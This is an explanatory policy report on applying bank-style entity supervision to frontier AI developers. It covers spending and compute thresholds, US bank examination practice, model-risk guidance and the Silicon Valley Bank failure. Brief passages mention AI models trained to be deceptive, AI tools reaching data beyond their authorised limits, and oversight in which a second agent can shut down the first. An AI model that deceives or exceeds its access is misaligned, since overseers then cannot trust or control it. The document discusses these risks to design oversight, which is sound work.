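# Bank supervision and broadcast regulation as models for overseeing AI companies

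## What it means to regulate a company rather than its products

Bank supervision and broadcast regulation are long-established systems for overseeing private companies as organisations. Government officials look at who owns and runs a company, how it controls its risks and what it tells the government, as well as what it sells or transmits. Some legal scholars and legislators now want similar oversight of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually called frontier developers. Statutes define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and often by revenue too.

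This report compares AI companies with banks and broadcasters because both are private firms on which many other people depend. Savers and employers can lose money when a bank fails even though they had no say in its lending, and a radio station occupies a frequency that nobody else nearby can use. Governments have also overseen both as institutions for about a century, and American banks for longer. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) traces state oversight of American banks to the decades before the Civil War, and federal oversight to the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864. Most other developed countries formalised their oversight of banks only after the banking crises of the 1930s. The US federal government began licensing broadcasters in the public interest in the 1920s.

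### Products, uses and organisations

Medicines are the familiar example of product approval. A manufacturer submits evidence about one drug, and an agency decides whether it may go on sale. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) retells the best-known American example. In 1961 Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job at the US Food and Drug Administration, received a supposedly routine application for thalidomide, a sleep aid that women also took for morning sickness. Despite heavy pressure from the manufacturer, she withheld approval by repeatedly asking for better clinical evidence. In Germany alone, an estimated 10,000 babies died or were born with missing or shortened limbs because of the drug.

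A speed limit, by contrast, regulates how a car is used. It applies to people while they are driving, and the carmaker is not liable when a driver exceeds it.

Bank supervisors examine the bank itself rather than reviewing each of its thousands of loans beforehand. They check whether it has enough capital to absorb losses, whether its managers understand the risks they are taking, and whether its records are accurate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, give a reason for treating banks and drugs differently. A drug already on the market does not normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight.

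Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of the kind of company it is, rather than because of a particular product (for AI, a particular model) or use. Most industries are subject to a mixture of entity-based rules and rules about products or uses. Drug companies, for example, have to let inspectors into their factories, and banks have to follow rules about individual products such as mortgages.

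### Supervision

Supervision is the most developed form of entity-based regulation. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines it by officials' power to obtain non-public information from a company and their discretion over how to act on it. Oversight is therefore continuous and doesn't need an incident to trigger it. Supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. If something worries them, they may offer informal advice, require a change in the business, delay a product or begin formal enforcement.

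Enforcing a rule after a breach is a different job from supervision. An enforcement lawyer starts from a suspected violation, gathers evidence and tries to prove that the company broke a rule it could have read in advance. A supervisor can act without suspecting a violation. In Van Loo's example, an official thinks a company's procedure for reviewing legal complaints will probably miss future violations, and asks the company to change it although nothing illegal has happened. American officials have learned that the two jobs combine badly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, founded after the 2008 financial crisis, used to send enforcement lawyers along on its routine bank examinations, but stopped because bankers kept objecting.

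Even within banking, people disagree about how much of supervision is discretion. The Federal Reserve's 2016 handbook described supervision as making sure that banks comply with the rules and operate safely and soundly. Conti-Brown and Vanatta think this is far too narrow. They prefer the Federal Reserve's 1954 definition, which listed eleven functions, including advising small banks, making managers correct unsound conditions, approving mergers and liquidating banks. Hirtle and Lucca (2015), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, likewise wrote in *Just Released* that the scope of supervision is "much broader" than checking compliance.

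The drawback of this breadth is that supervisors work largely in secret, and a bank may not know what will satisfy them until they say so. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in 2020 that supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". The lawyer Margaret Tahyar had made a similar complaint to the US Senate a year earlier, calling the old truce between supervisory secrecy and the rule of law "untenable" (Tahyar 2019). Quarles's predecessor, Daniel Tarullo, answered that Congress gave bank supervision a strong basis in statute, and that general rules alone cannot govern a continuing relationship between officials and very different banks. The same objection would apply to supervision in any other industry. Wills supports supervision for AI developers but accepts in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*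 that governments should use it only where no other kind of regulation can do the job.

### Duties that attach to an organisation

Two banking texts show what the law can require of a company itself. One is the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), 29 principles that bank supervisors from many countries have agreed on. The other is the *Fundamental Rules*, eight one-sentence rules that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the British bank supervisor, has applied since 2014. Together they contain six kinds of duty.

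A company may first need permission to operate. Under the Basel principles, only licensed and supervised institutions may take deposits from the public as banks or use the word "bank" in their names, and the licensing authority can refuse an application that does not meet its criteria. To assess the fitness of owners and managers, the authority identifies the major shareholders, including those who hold shares through intermediaries, and checks proposed directors and senior managers for expertise, integrity, conflicts of interest and past misconduct. After a licence is granted, the supervisor can still block the sale of a controlling stake.

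Once the company is running, the regulator requires it to have adequate internal controls. The PRA says a firm must have "effective risk strategies and risk management systems" and must organise its affairs responsibly. The firm designs these systems, and the supervisor judges whether they are adequate. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws on financial and nuclear regulation, supervisors generally start by assessing the quality of a firm's risk management and leave the firm to manage the risks. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the firm's summaries are inadequate or misleading.

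Reporting means sending the supervisor specified information at regular intervals and on demand, in a form that allows comparison between banks. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to verify these reports independently and to punish misreporting. Under the duty of candour, the PRA requires a firm to be open and cooperative and to disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if the regulator has not asked for it. A separate rule requires firms to let PRA representatives into their business premises during reasonable hours, with or without warning.

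The remaining duty is to prepare for an orderly exit, so that if a bank fails, the authorities can wind it up with as little disruption as possible to the services customers rely on. Under the Basel principles, supervisors can make a healthy bank change its structure, or even its business strategy, if they think the present one would make an orderly exit harder.

The supervisor backs all six with discretionary powers, which include restricting a bank's activities, stopping payments to shareholders, replacing managers, barring individuals from the industry and revoking the licence. It may use them when it judges a practice unsafe, even if the bank has broken no rule.

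### The case for an entity-based trigger

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan apply this way of thinking to AI. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office before their paper appeared in July 2025, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They mainly ask what should bring a frontier developer under regulation. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and they leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

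Much of the paper attacks model-based rules, using California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 as its example. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The number was a proxy for "the next generation of models", and it soon became outdated. In September 2024, the month in which the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

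The operations used in training are also hard to count. A law would have to specify whether the total includes the computing that generated artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted. It would also have to specify whether it covers a successor that needs little computing but uses a better design produced by a covered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they worry that states will answer them differently and that companies will arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. But researchers still dispute how to measure these properties, and developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding one triggered regulation.

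Their most important objection, for a comparison with banks, is that some dangers do not lie in any single model. A developer may guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government obtains it. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them crosses a threshold. A rule about the properties of models would address none of these dangers, but duties concerning controls and candour could.

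Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules work no better. If training has made a model deceptive, the customer who deploys it can rarely detect the problem and may be its victim. Legislators also have to foresee uses that keep multiplying. One use-based bill, House Bill 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was broad enough to catch a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That is an aggressive reading, and they concede that a court might reject it. Their broader point, that a use-based law can burden far more people than a law aimed at a handful of developers,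 does not depend on that reading.

They suggest replacing both with a trigger based on spending. A "covered frontier developer" would be any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. They see this trigger as more stable because the list of companies that spend such sums changes more slowly than the models do. A legislator without technical training can also follow the list, and small companies would not be covered.

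Regulating the company rather than each model also simplifies its duties. A law that requires disclosure for each new model has to define "new", which is awkward when developers constantly adjust and recombine existing models. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. The law might require only disclosure, add a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or go as far as the licensing and continuous inspections used for nuclear power.

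### Which companies count

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede two problems. The lesser one is that a company could evade regulation by spreading its research budget over several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance through the common control tests of banking law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry where only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The reply is convincing for firms as large as these.

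The other problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, supervising only the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the rest. They maintain only that the leading firms would still need watching, because new kinds of risk would appear there first.

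Other lawyers treat this as a reason to keep regulation focused on the model. Three months earlier, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had argued that the special problem of advanced models comes from the models themselves and "not their creators (who vary considerably)". They preferred computing thresholds to thresholds based on the developer. More training, they argued, still tends to produce a better model for any given amount of computing at the time of use, and most developers can easily tell whether they are over the threshold. They agreed that any number goes out of date, and proposed revising it regularly and testing directly what models can do.

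This is a strong objection, but it applies to computing thresholds as well. A small company can use distillation to train a cheap model to imitate the answers of an expensive one, and Arnold and Bernardo admit that the result may perform much like the original while staying below the threshold. Spending and computing both measure effort, and the effort needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling, so the choice of figure matters a great deal. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill also uses a spending threshold, but sets it at $100 million in a year, with at least $5 million on a single model. The $100 million is a tenth of the annual figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

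Open releases are even harder to supervise. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's final report, credits open models with benefits for science, privacy and competition, but adds that they may be easier to misuse and that their developers may be poorly placed to track what happens to them. A supervisor could question a covered company before it published the weights, but closing the company afterwards would not retrieve them, so the comparison with banking fails at that point. The report suggests collecting figures from the companies that host models for download or run them for customers, which would still mean regulating organisations, but different ones.

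California has since combined the two approaches. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added a revenue test to an existing computing test to spare smaller start-ups. The revenue threshold was then $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above that amount in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates together keeps a company from avoiding the threshold by developing its models through a low-revenue subsidiary. A company with modest revenues that trained a very capable model would still escape the duties reserved for large developers.

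## How examiners supervise large American banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and examines national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises some of the banks that take them, and the Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own the largest banks. The agencies do most of this work in private. In one of the most detailed public accounts, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017), Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues used staff records that run to 2014 to describe how their employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, supervised the biggest firms. They set out to explain the work and did not judge how well the New York Fed did it.

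### The legal basis

Supervisors' main legal power concerns "unsafe or unsound" banking practices. As Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, early supervisors had few options between warning a bank and putting it out of business. The OCC could close a bank, and the FDIC could withdraw its deposit insurance, which had much the same effect. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, and remove officials who had broken the law or whose unsafe conduct had certain consequences. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added fines. The agencies also have indirect influence because banks need their approval to merge, and banks tend to fix problems more diligently when a merger depends on it.

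Congress has never stated how safe a bank has to be. Tarullo thinks supervisors need discretion because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental inspector can measure a factory's emissions. Regulators instead set limits on things they can count, chiefly capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks then adapt to the limits. Early international rules required capital only against promises to lend for more than a year, so banks began to offer credit lines that lasted just under a year. These complied with the rule but carried more risk than regulators had assumed.

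The public could not see this happening, but two supervisors at the New York Fed saw it and reported it. Tarullo considers finding lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule to be the supervisor's distinctive job. Some people worry that AI developers will engage in the same kind of conduct by training models just below a computing threshold.

### The year's work

In February 2016 the Federal Reserve classed 16 financial companies as the largest and most complex it supervised, and the New York Fed was responsible for 12 of them. Each company had its own supervisory team. In 2014 these teams had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty models, added about nine more, bringing the total to roughly 20 people per company.

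A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Team members normally have to move to another bank within five years, partly to keep them from adopting the bank's point of view. Since 2000, the senior officers had stayed only about 2.3 years on average, a short time to get to know a company of that size. The teams used to have offices inside the banks and spent about 90% of their hours there. By 2014 the figure had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building. By then they could read a bank's systems remotely, and their managers thought some distance would make them more independent.

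The team plans its work at the start of the year. It identifies the main risks at its bank, and the senior officer drafts a list of subjects to study in depth. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities for all the largest firms and reviews them twice a year. The bank does not see the plan. The team often has more to examine than it has time for, and ideally the plan leaves some hours free for surprises.

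Much of the team's work from then on is reading. The bank files its regulatory reports and gives the team access to its internal reporting systems. The team receives figures on profits, risks and internal controls daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and may request anything else the bank produces. It is especially interested in papers written for senior managers and the board, since these show what the decision makers knew. Nobody can study all of this closely, so staff mainly look for changes since the previous report.

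The team also meets with people at every level of management. The senior officer meets with the chief executive and directors, financial analysts with the chief financial officer, and risk specialists with the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Some meetings have no fixed agenda. A supervisor might ask an executive, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often ask several people the same question because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

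When something worries the team, it can investigate informally, with extra meetings, data requests and checks on a few transactions, or open a formal examination. A targeted examination compares one part of the bank's business with the bank's own policies, with regulations or with what other banks do. The team announces the examination in a letter that also requests documents, and writes a memo listing the questions it wants to answer and the tests it will run. After running them, it records its conclusions in further memos, presents them to the bank at a closing meeting and sends a written report.

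Formal examinations are slow because colleagues and managers review every stage, and teams often prefer to work informally. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, 189 staff worked on the largest firms in 2014. Examinations of single firms took up the time of only about 25 of them, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous duties took up the time of 113.

In other examinations, called horizontal reviews, supervisors ask several banks the same questions at once to learn whether a weakness affects one bank or the whole industry. The largest are regular programmes covering capital (using stress tests), liquidity, and plans for recovery or an orderly exit. The capital review covered 33 firms in 2016.

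Once a year the team turns what it has learned into a rating. For banks themselves the agencies use CAMELS, an acronym for the six things that examiners grade:

- **Capital:** the cushion against losses.
- **Asset quality:** chiefly, how likely borrowers are to repay.
- **Management:** how well the bank's leaders run it and control its risks.
- **Earnings:** whether the bank makes enough money.
- **Liquidity:** whether it can find cash when customers want it.
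- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how much it would lose if, for example, interest rates moved.

Examiners rate each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to get approval before changing its directors or senior managers. Under a 1999 law, a bank needs an overall rating of 1 or 2 to count as "well managed", and without that status it cannot belong to the same group as an investment bank.

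The Federal Reserve rates large holding companies under a separate system that covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. At the time of the New York study, it still used an older scale from 1 to 5. The team proposed the ratings and gave its reasons, and the central committee then reviewed all the largest firms together to keep ratings consistent across the country.

### Findings and penalties

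Examiners send their findings in writing to the bank's board or one of its executive committees. A "matter requiring attention" is a weakness that examiners tell the bank to correct within a reasonable time. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is a serious risk, a significant breach of the law, or an earlier criticism that the bank has neglected. The bank normally responds with a plan, which the examiners review. They later test the result, partly by using the work of the bank's internal auditors, and close the finding only if they think the improvement will last.

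Closing a finding can take a long time. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones to the largest firms it supervised. About half of the ordinary findings were still open at the end of that period, and those that had been closed took 1.4 years on average. A large bank typically has many findings open at once. Over the same years, these firms received only about 20 formal enforcement actions, so nearly all the pressure on them came through letters that the public never saw.

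| Step | What it involves | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | A supervisor makes an observation or suggestion | No |
| Supervisory finding | The bank must correct a weakness, urgently if necessary | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank and the Federal Reserve agree how to correct several weaknesses, often with restrictions in the meantime | No |
| "4(m)" agreement | A holding company must deal with inadequate capital, poor management or forbidden activities | No |
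| Written agreement or consent order | The bank accepts a course of action that has legal force | Usually |
| Order without consent, or a fine | The agency acts against the bank's wishes | Usually |

Supervisors can start at any step. If a bank breaks the terms of a formal action, they can fine it, make it sell assets or restrict its growth. The Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo's growth by capping its total assets for years. Supervisors can also remove a person from a bank, which can end that person's career without closing the bank.

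### What secrecy gains and costs

The Federal Reserve treats ratings, findings and the private agreements in the table as confidential supervisory information. Confidentiality makes sense in banking because depositors pay little attention to a bank's condition until something frightens them, and then they rush to withdraw their money before others do. A published warning about a bank's funding could therefore start the run that supervisors were trying to prevent. Managers may also be franker in their internal papers if they do not expect them to be published.

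According to Tarullo, the drawback of secrecy is that it conceals leniency much better than severity. A bank knows when an examiner has gone too far, and can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress. If the examiner overlooks a faulty risk model, even the examiner's superiors will find it hard to notice, and outsiders may learn of it only when the bank loses money, perhaps years later. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate every bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, but these reports mostly concern small banks and cannot cover the failures that supervisors prevented.

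Secrecy also lets an agency's leaders weaken a rule without changing its text. They can tell examiners to be less strict, or require more evidence before any enforcement, without inviting public comment as they would for a new regulation. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". He doubts that publishing more would solve the problem, because supervisors might put less in writing and disclosure can't reveal dangers they missed.

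### Independent challenge of a bank's models

One branch of bank supervision already deals with software that makes predictions. Banks use quantitative models to score borrowers, estimate trading losses and detect money laundering, and a bad model can lead to bad decisions on a large scale. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on this risk. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and on 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

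The central idea, "effective challenge", generally carries over from the old letter to the new one, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It means critical review of a model by people with enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

A bank keeps an inventory of its models and validates each one, generally before first using it. Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its estimates with actual outcomes, and check whether its performance worsens as markets or customers change. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor won't share its code or data.

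Davis Polk, another law firm, says critics widely regarded the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The new version is shorter, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and calls for the most rigour with the models that matter most to a bank's business. It is also weaker, because the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Kelly, a former regulator who now advises on model risk, approves of the change. She thinks the old guidance encouraged box-ticking that did more to protect banks from their supervisors than from losses.

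The guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a system that estimates whether a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the kinds of system for which frontier developers are best known, and each bank must choose suitable controls for them under its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, says that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

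*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a June Reuters report published in The Daily Record, relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. They said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, during routine examinations, to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners want to know whether an AI tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, who has the authority to intervene, whether the bank can switch the tool off, and what it would do if a vendor suffered a security breach. For now they are mostly gathering information. The sources also said that the technology was moving much faster than the normal rulemaking cycle, but supervisors can question banks well before a rule is ready to be written.

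Kelly suggests how effective challenge might extend to AI agents. A second agent could test the first agent's decisions and shut that agent down if necessary. People would review any change an agent made to its own workflow and could veto important decisions. She insists that named individuals remain accountable throughout.

### The turn towards material financial risk

Since 2025 new leaders at the agencies have been narrowing what examiners may object to. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed that a practice should generally count as unsafe or unsound only if continuing it would be likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has indicated that its policy follows the same standard.

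In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed how it rates large holding companies. A company can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Under operating principles that the Federal Reserve updated in April 2026, examiners need specific approval for any horizontal review. Tarullo also cites an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

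Bowman argued in a June 2025 speech that supervisors should pay less attention to processes and documentation and more to financial harm. Banks had complained that examiners marked down their management when their finances were sound. Her argument has some merit. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors concentrated on its procedures for managing liquidity and neglected its worsening liquidity. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes issue findings over minor matters, or insist on a standard "best practice" when a bank's own method works just as well.

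Tarullo nevertheless calls the new policy "badly misguided". A weak process may cause no loss for years, and a bank's capital can look satisfactory until a shock exposes the weakness. Outsiders cannot tell which processes examiners are now neglecting, and these might include checks on the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Tarullo oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve before these leaders arrived, so he is hardly neutral, but he also criticizes the system they inherited. He writes that it was "usually fairly effective" but occasionally failed, sometimes spectacularly, even under leaders who wanted it to be strict.

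He blames this on the way agencies manage their staff more than on regulatory capture in its crudest form, in which examiners go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. Banks have good reason to hire rigorous people, and research he cites suggests that they recruit supervisors for their expertise. Agency leaders announce priorities, which pile up into a checklist. An examiner who skips an item to follow a hunch risks a reprimand now, whereas the bank's failure is a remote possibility. Strict leaders make the list longer, which leaves less time to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

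Political pressure works in the same direction, because borrowers want credit and few people worry about bank failures in good times. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on the risks of lending against commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties attacked it, and at a hearing that September they warned it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

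The agencies may also be losing some of their protection from the White House. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. Officials have more reason to favour current lending over long-term stability if a president can dismiss them at will.

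Tarullo's most hopeful remedy is an AI system that would search the agencies' public and confidential data for signs of trouble at each bank. Examiners would have to investigate what it flagged and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Career concerns would not affect what the system flagged, and investigators could later see who had dismissed a warning. He admits this is speculative. It would also do little about leaders who do not want to find problems.

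### Examining a frontier developer's controls

An examination of a frontier developer could follow much the same steps. Suppose examiners wanted to know how a company decides that a new model is safe to release. They would request its written safety policy, the test results and the papers given to the executives who approved the release. They would check whether the summary those executives read matched the test results. Then they would separately ask the head of testing, the product manager and a director how the company had reached its decision.

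Examiners could apply the principle of effective challenge to AI companies with little change. They would check whether the people testing a model understood it well enough to criticise it, whether their pay or promotion depended on its release, and whether they had ever succeeded in delaying a release. They would ask for an inventory of models, including any the company uses only internally, with the date each was last tested and a list of changes made since. If staff had begun using a model before testing was finished, the examiners would look for limits on that use.

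Examiners of AI companies could also borrow the questions that bank examiners now ask about AI, such as which data and systems an agent can reach, what stops it from going further, who may shut it down, and whether anyone has practised doing so. To check the security of a model's weights, they could compare a sample of the accounts with access against the company's rules, much as bank examiners test individual transactions. They would report any findings to the board with a deadline for corrections, then return to check whether the corrections had lasted.

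The current American standard for banks would be a poor guide to what counts as a serious finding at an AI developer. A developer can be financially sound while guarding its models badly, and other people would bear much of the damage, so an examiner who looked only for material financial risk could miss the problem. Bank examiners also work alongside detailed rules on capital and liquidity, in which regulators have already decided roughly how much risk to accept. Tarullo points out that where no such rule exists, supervisors have to make that choice themselves. AI examiners would often have to make it too, unless legislators first decided how much risk a developer may impose on everyone else.

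## Silicon Valley Bank and the evidence on whether supervision works

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It was the third-largest bank failure in American history in dollar terms. The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its holding company. Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a review of its own examiners' work, along with many letters it would normally have kept secret, so outsiders can study this case unusually closely.

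The review has limits. Its staff were judging their own employer, although they had not supervised SVB themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review warns that they wrote quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. Michael Barr, who ordered the review, had succeeded Randal Quarles as vice chair for supervision, and the staff partly blamed policies from Quarles's time.

### How the bank failed

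According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, SVB grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. Median growth among 19 similar banks was 33% over the same period, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of SVB's deposits were in accounts above the $250,000 insurance limit, so those depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

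SVB put much of this money into long-term securities when interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, newly issued securities paid more, so the old ones lost market value. A bank gets its money back if it can hold such securities until they mature, but takes the loss if it has to sell them early to repay depositors. SVB's depositors were already withdrawing money because investment in technology had slowed and young companies were living off their cash.

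SVB had exceeded one of its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017. The limit applied to an estimate of how a change in interest rates would affect the present value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. Its managers cared more about interest income over the next year, which they expected to rise with rates. In March 2022 they began removing hedges, contracts that protected the bank against rising rates, and took the profit. In April they responded to the exceeded limit by assuming that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer, which reduced the reported risk without changing the securities the bank held.

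The managers did something similar with the bank's internal liquidity stress test, a test of whether the bank could meet heavy withdrawals. At the end of August 2022 it showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October the managers changed two sets of assumptions, which together cut the amount required by about $13 billion.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The next day its customers, many of whom shared investors and followed the same social media, withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together, the two sums were roughly 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits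 over 16 days. California's banking regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March, and the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion.

### What examiners missed

From 2017 to 2021 examiners gave SVB the best possible rating for liquidity and the second-best for everything else. They relied on a standard measure that treated deposits as stable unless they were large fixed-term deposits or came through brokers. SVB scored well on it even though its deposits came from a small group of customers with very large, uninsured accounts. Because the rating was high, the guidelines called for only a light check. One examiner typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio. Examiners did not consider interest-rate risk material at SVB until late 2022, so they never examined it thoroughly.

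Supervisors also had less time for Silicon Valley Bank as it grew. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB as a regional bank, a group for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. Until July 2018, the stricter large-bank group had started at $50 billion. After Congress relaxed the law for mid-sized banks, the Federal Reserve doubled that threshold, which delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

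Examiners could have gradually demanded more of SVB as it approached $100 billion in assets, but staff interviewed by the Federal Reserve said that the Fed's leaders in Washington did not want them to "pull forward" the large-bank requirements. Nobody had planned the handover when SVB moved to the large-bank group in February 2021. Only afterwards did the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB day to day, assemble a new team, with about 20 posts instead of roughly eight. The team took over in July and needed months to get to know the bank. Many of the new rules also had transition periods, and SVB would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

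The larger team quickly found weaknesses, including in SVB's liquidity management, but it also underestimated the danger they posed. In an August 2022 letter, supervisors told SVB that its liquidity buffer was sufficient, although the bank's own tests had been showing shortfalls since earlier that summer.

### What they saw and did not force the bank to fix

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Twelve of them were urgent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* sets out what examiners knew about the weaknesses that mattered most and how they responded.

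| Weakness | When examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management had not kept pace with growth | From 2018 | Rated management satisfactory until August 2022 |
| Poor control of interest-rate risk | Examinations for 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Gave advice at first, and issued a finding only in November 2022 |
| Unrealistic liquidity tests and emergency funding plans | November 2021 | Issued six findings, which SVB had not fully resolved when it failed |
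| Too few liquid assets to pass its own test, an apparent breach of regulation | Summer 2022 | Accepted the bank's description of an "operational" shortfall |
| No chief risk officer | April to December 2022 | Did not cite a breach, because the bank was looking for one |

In the autumn of 2021, the new team considered lowering SVB's governance rating. The previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials in San Francisco and Washington agreed that the new team needed more evidence before contradicting that judgment. Officials in Washington let the team postpone the rating by six months. The downgrade, SVB's first since at least 2017, came in August 2022.

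A rating that low normally leads to an informal enforcement action. Officials spent more than seven months preparing one, a memorandum of understanding for SVB to sign. The draft passed among the San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff in Washington and California's regulator. Officials delayed it further while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add to it, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

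Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting, although this was never written down as a policy. In 2021 examiners told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

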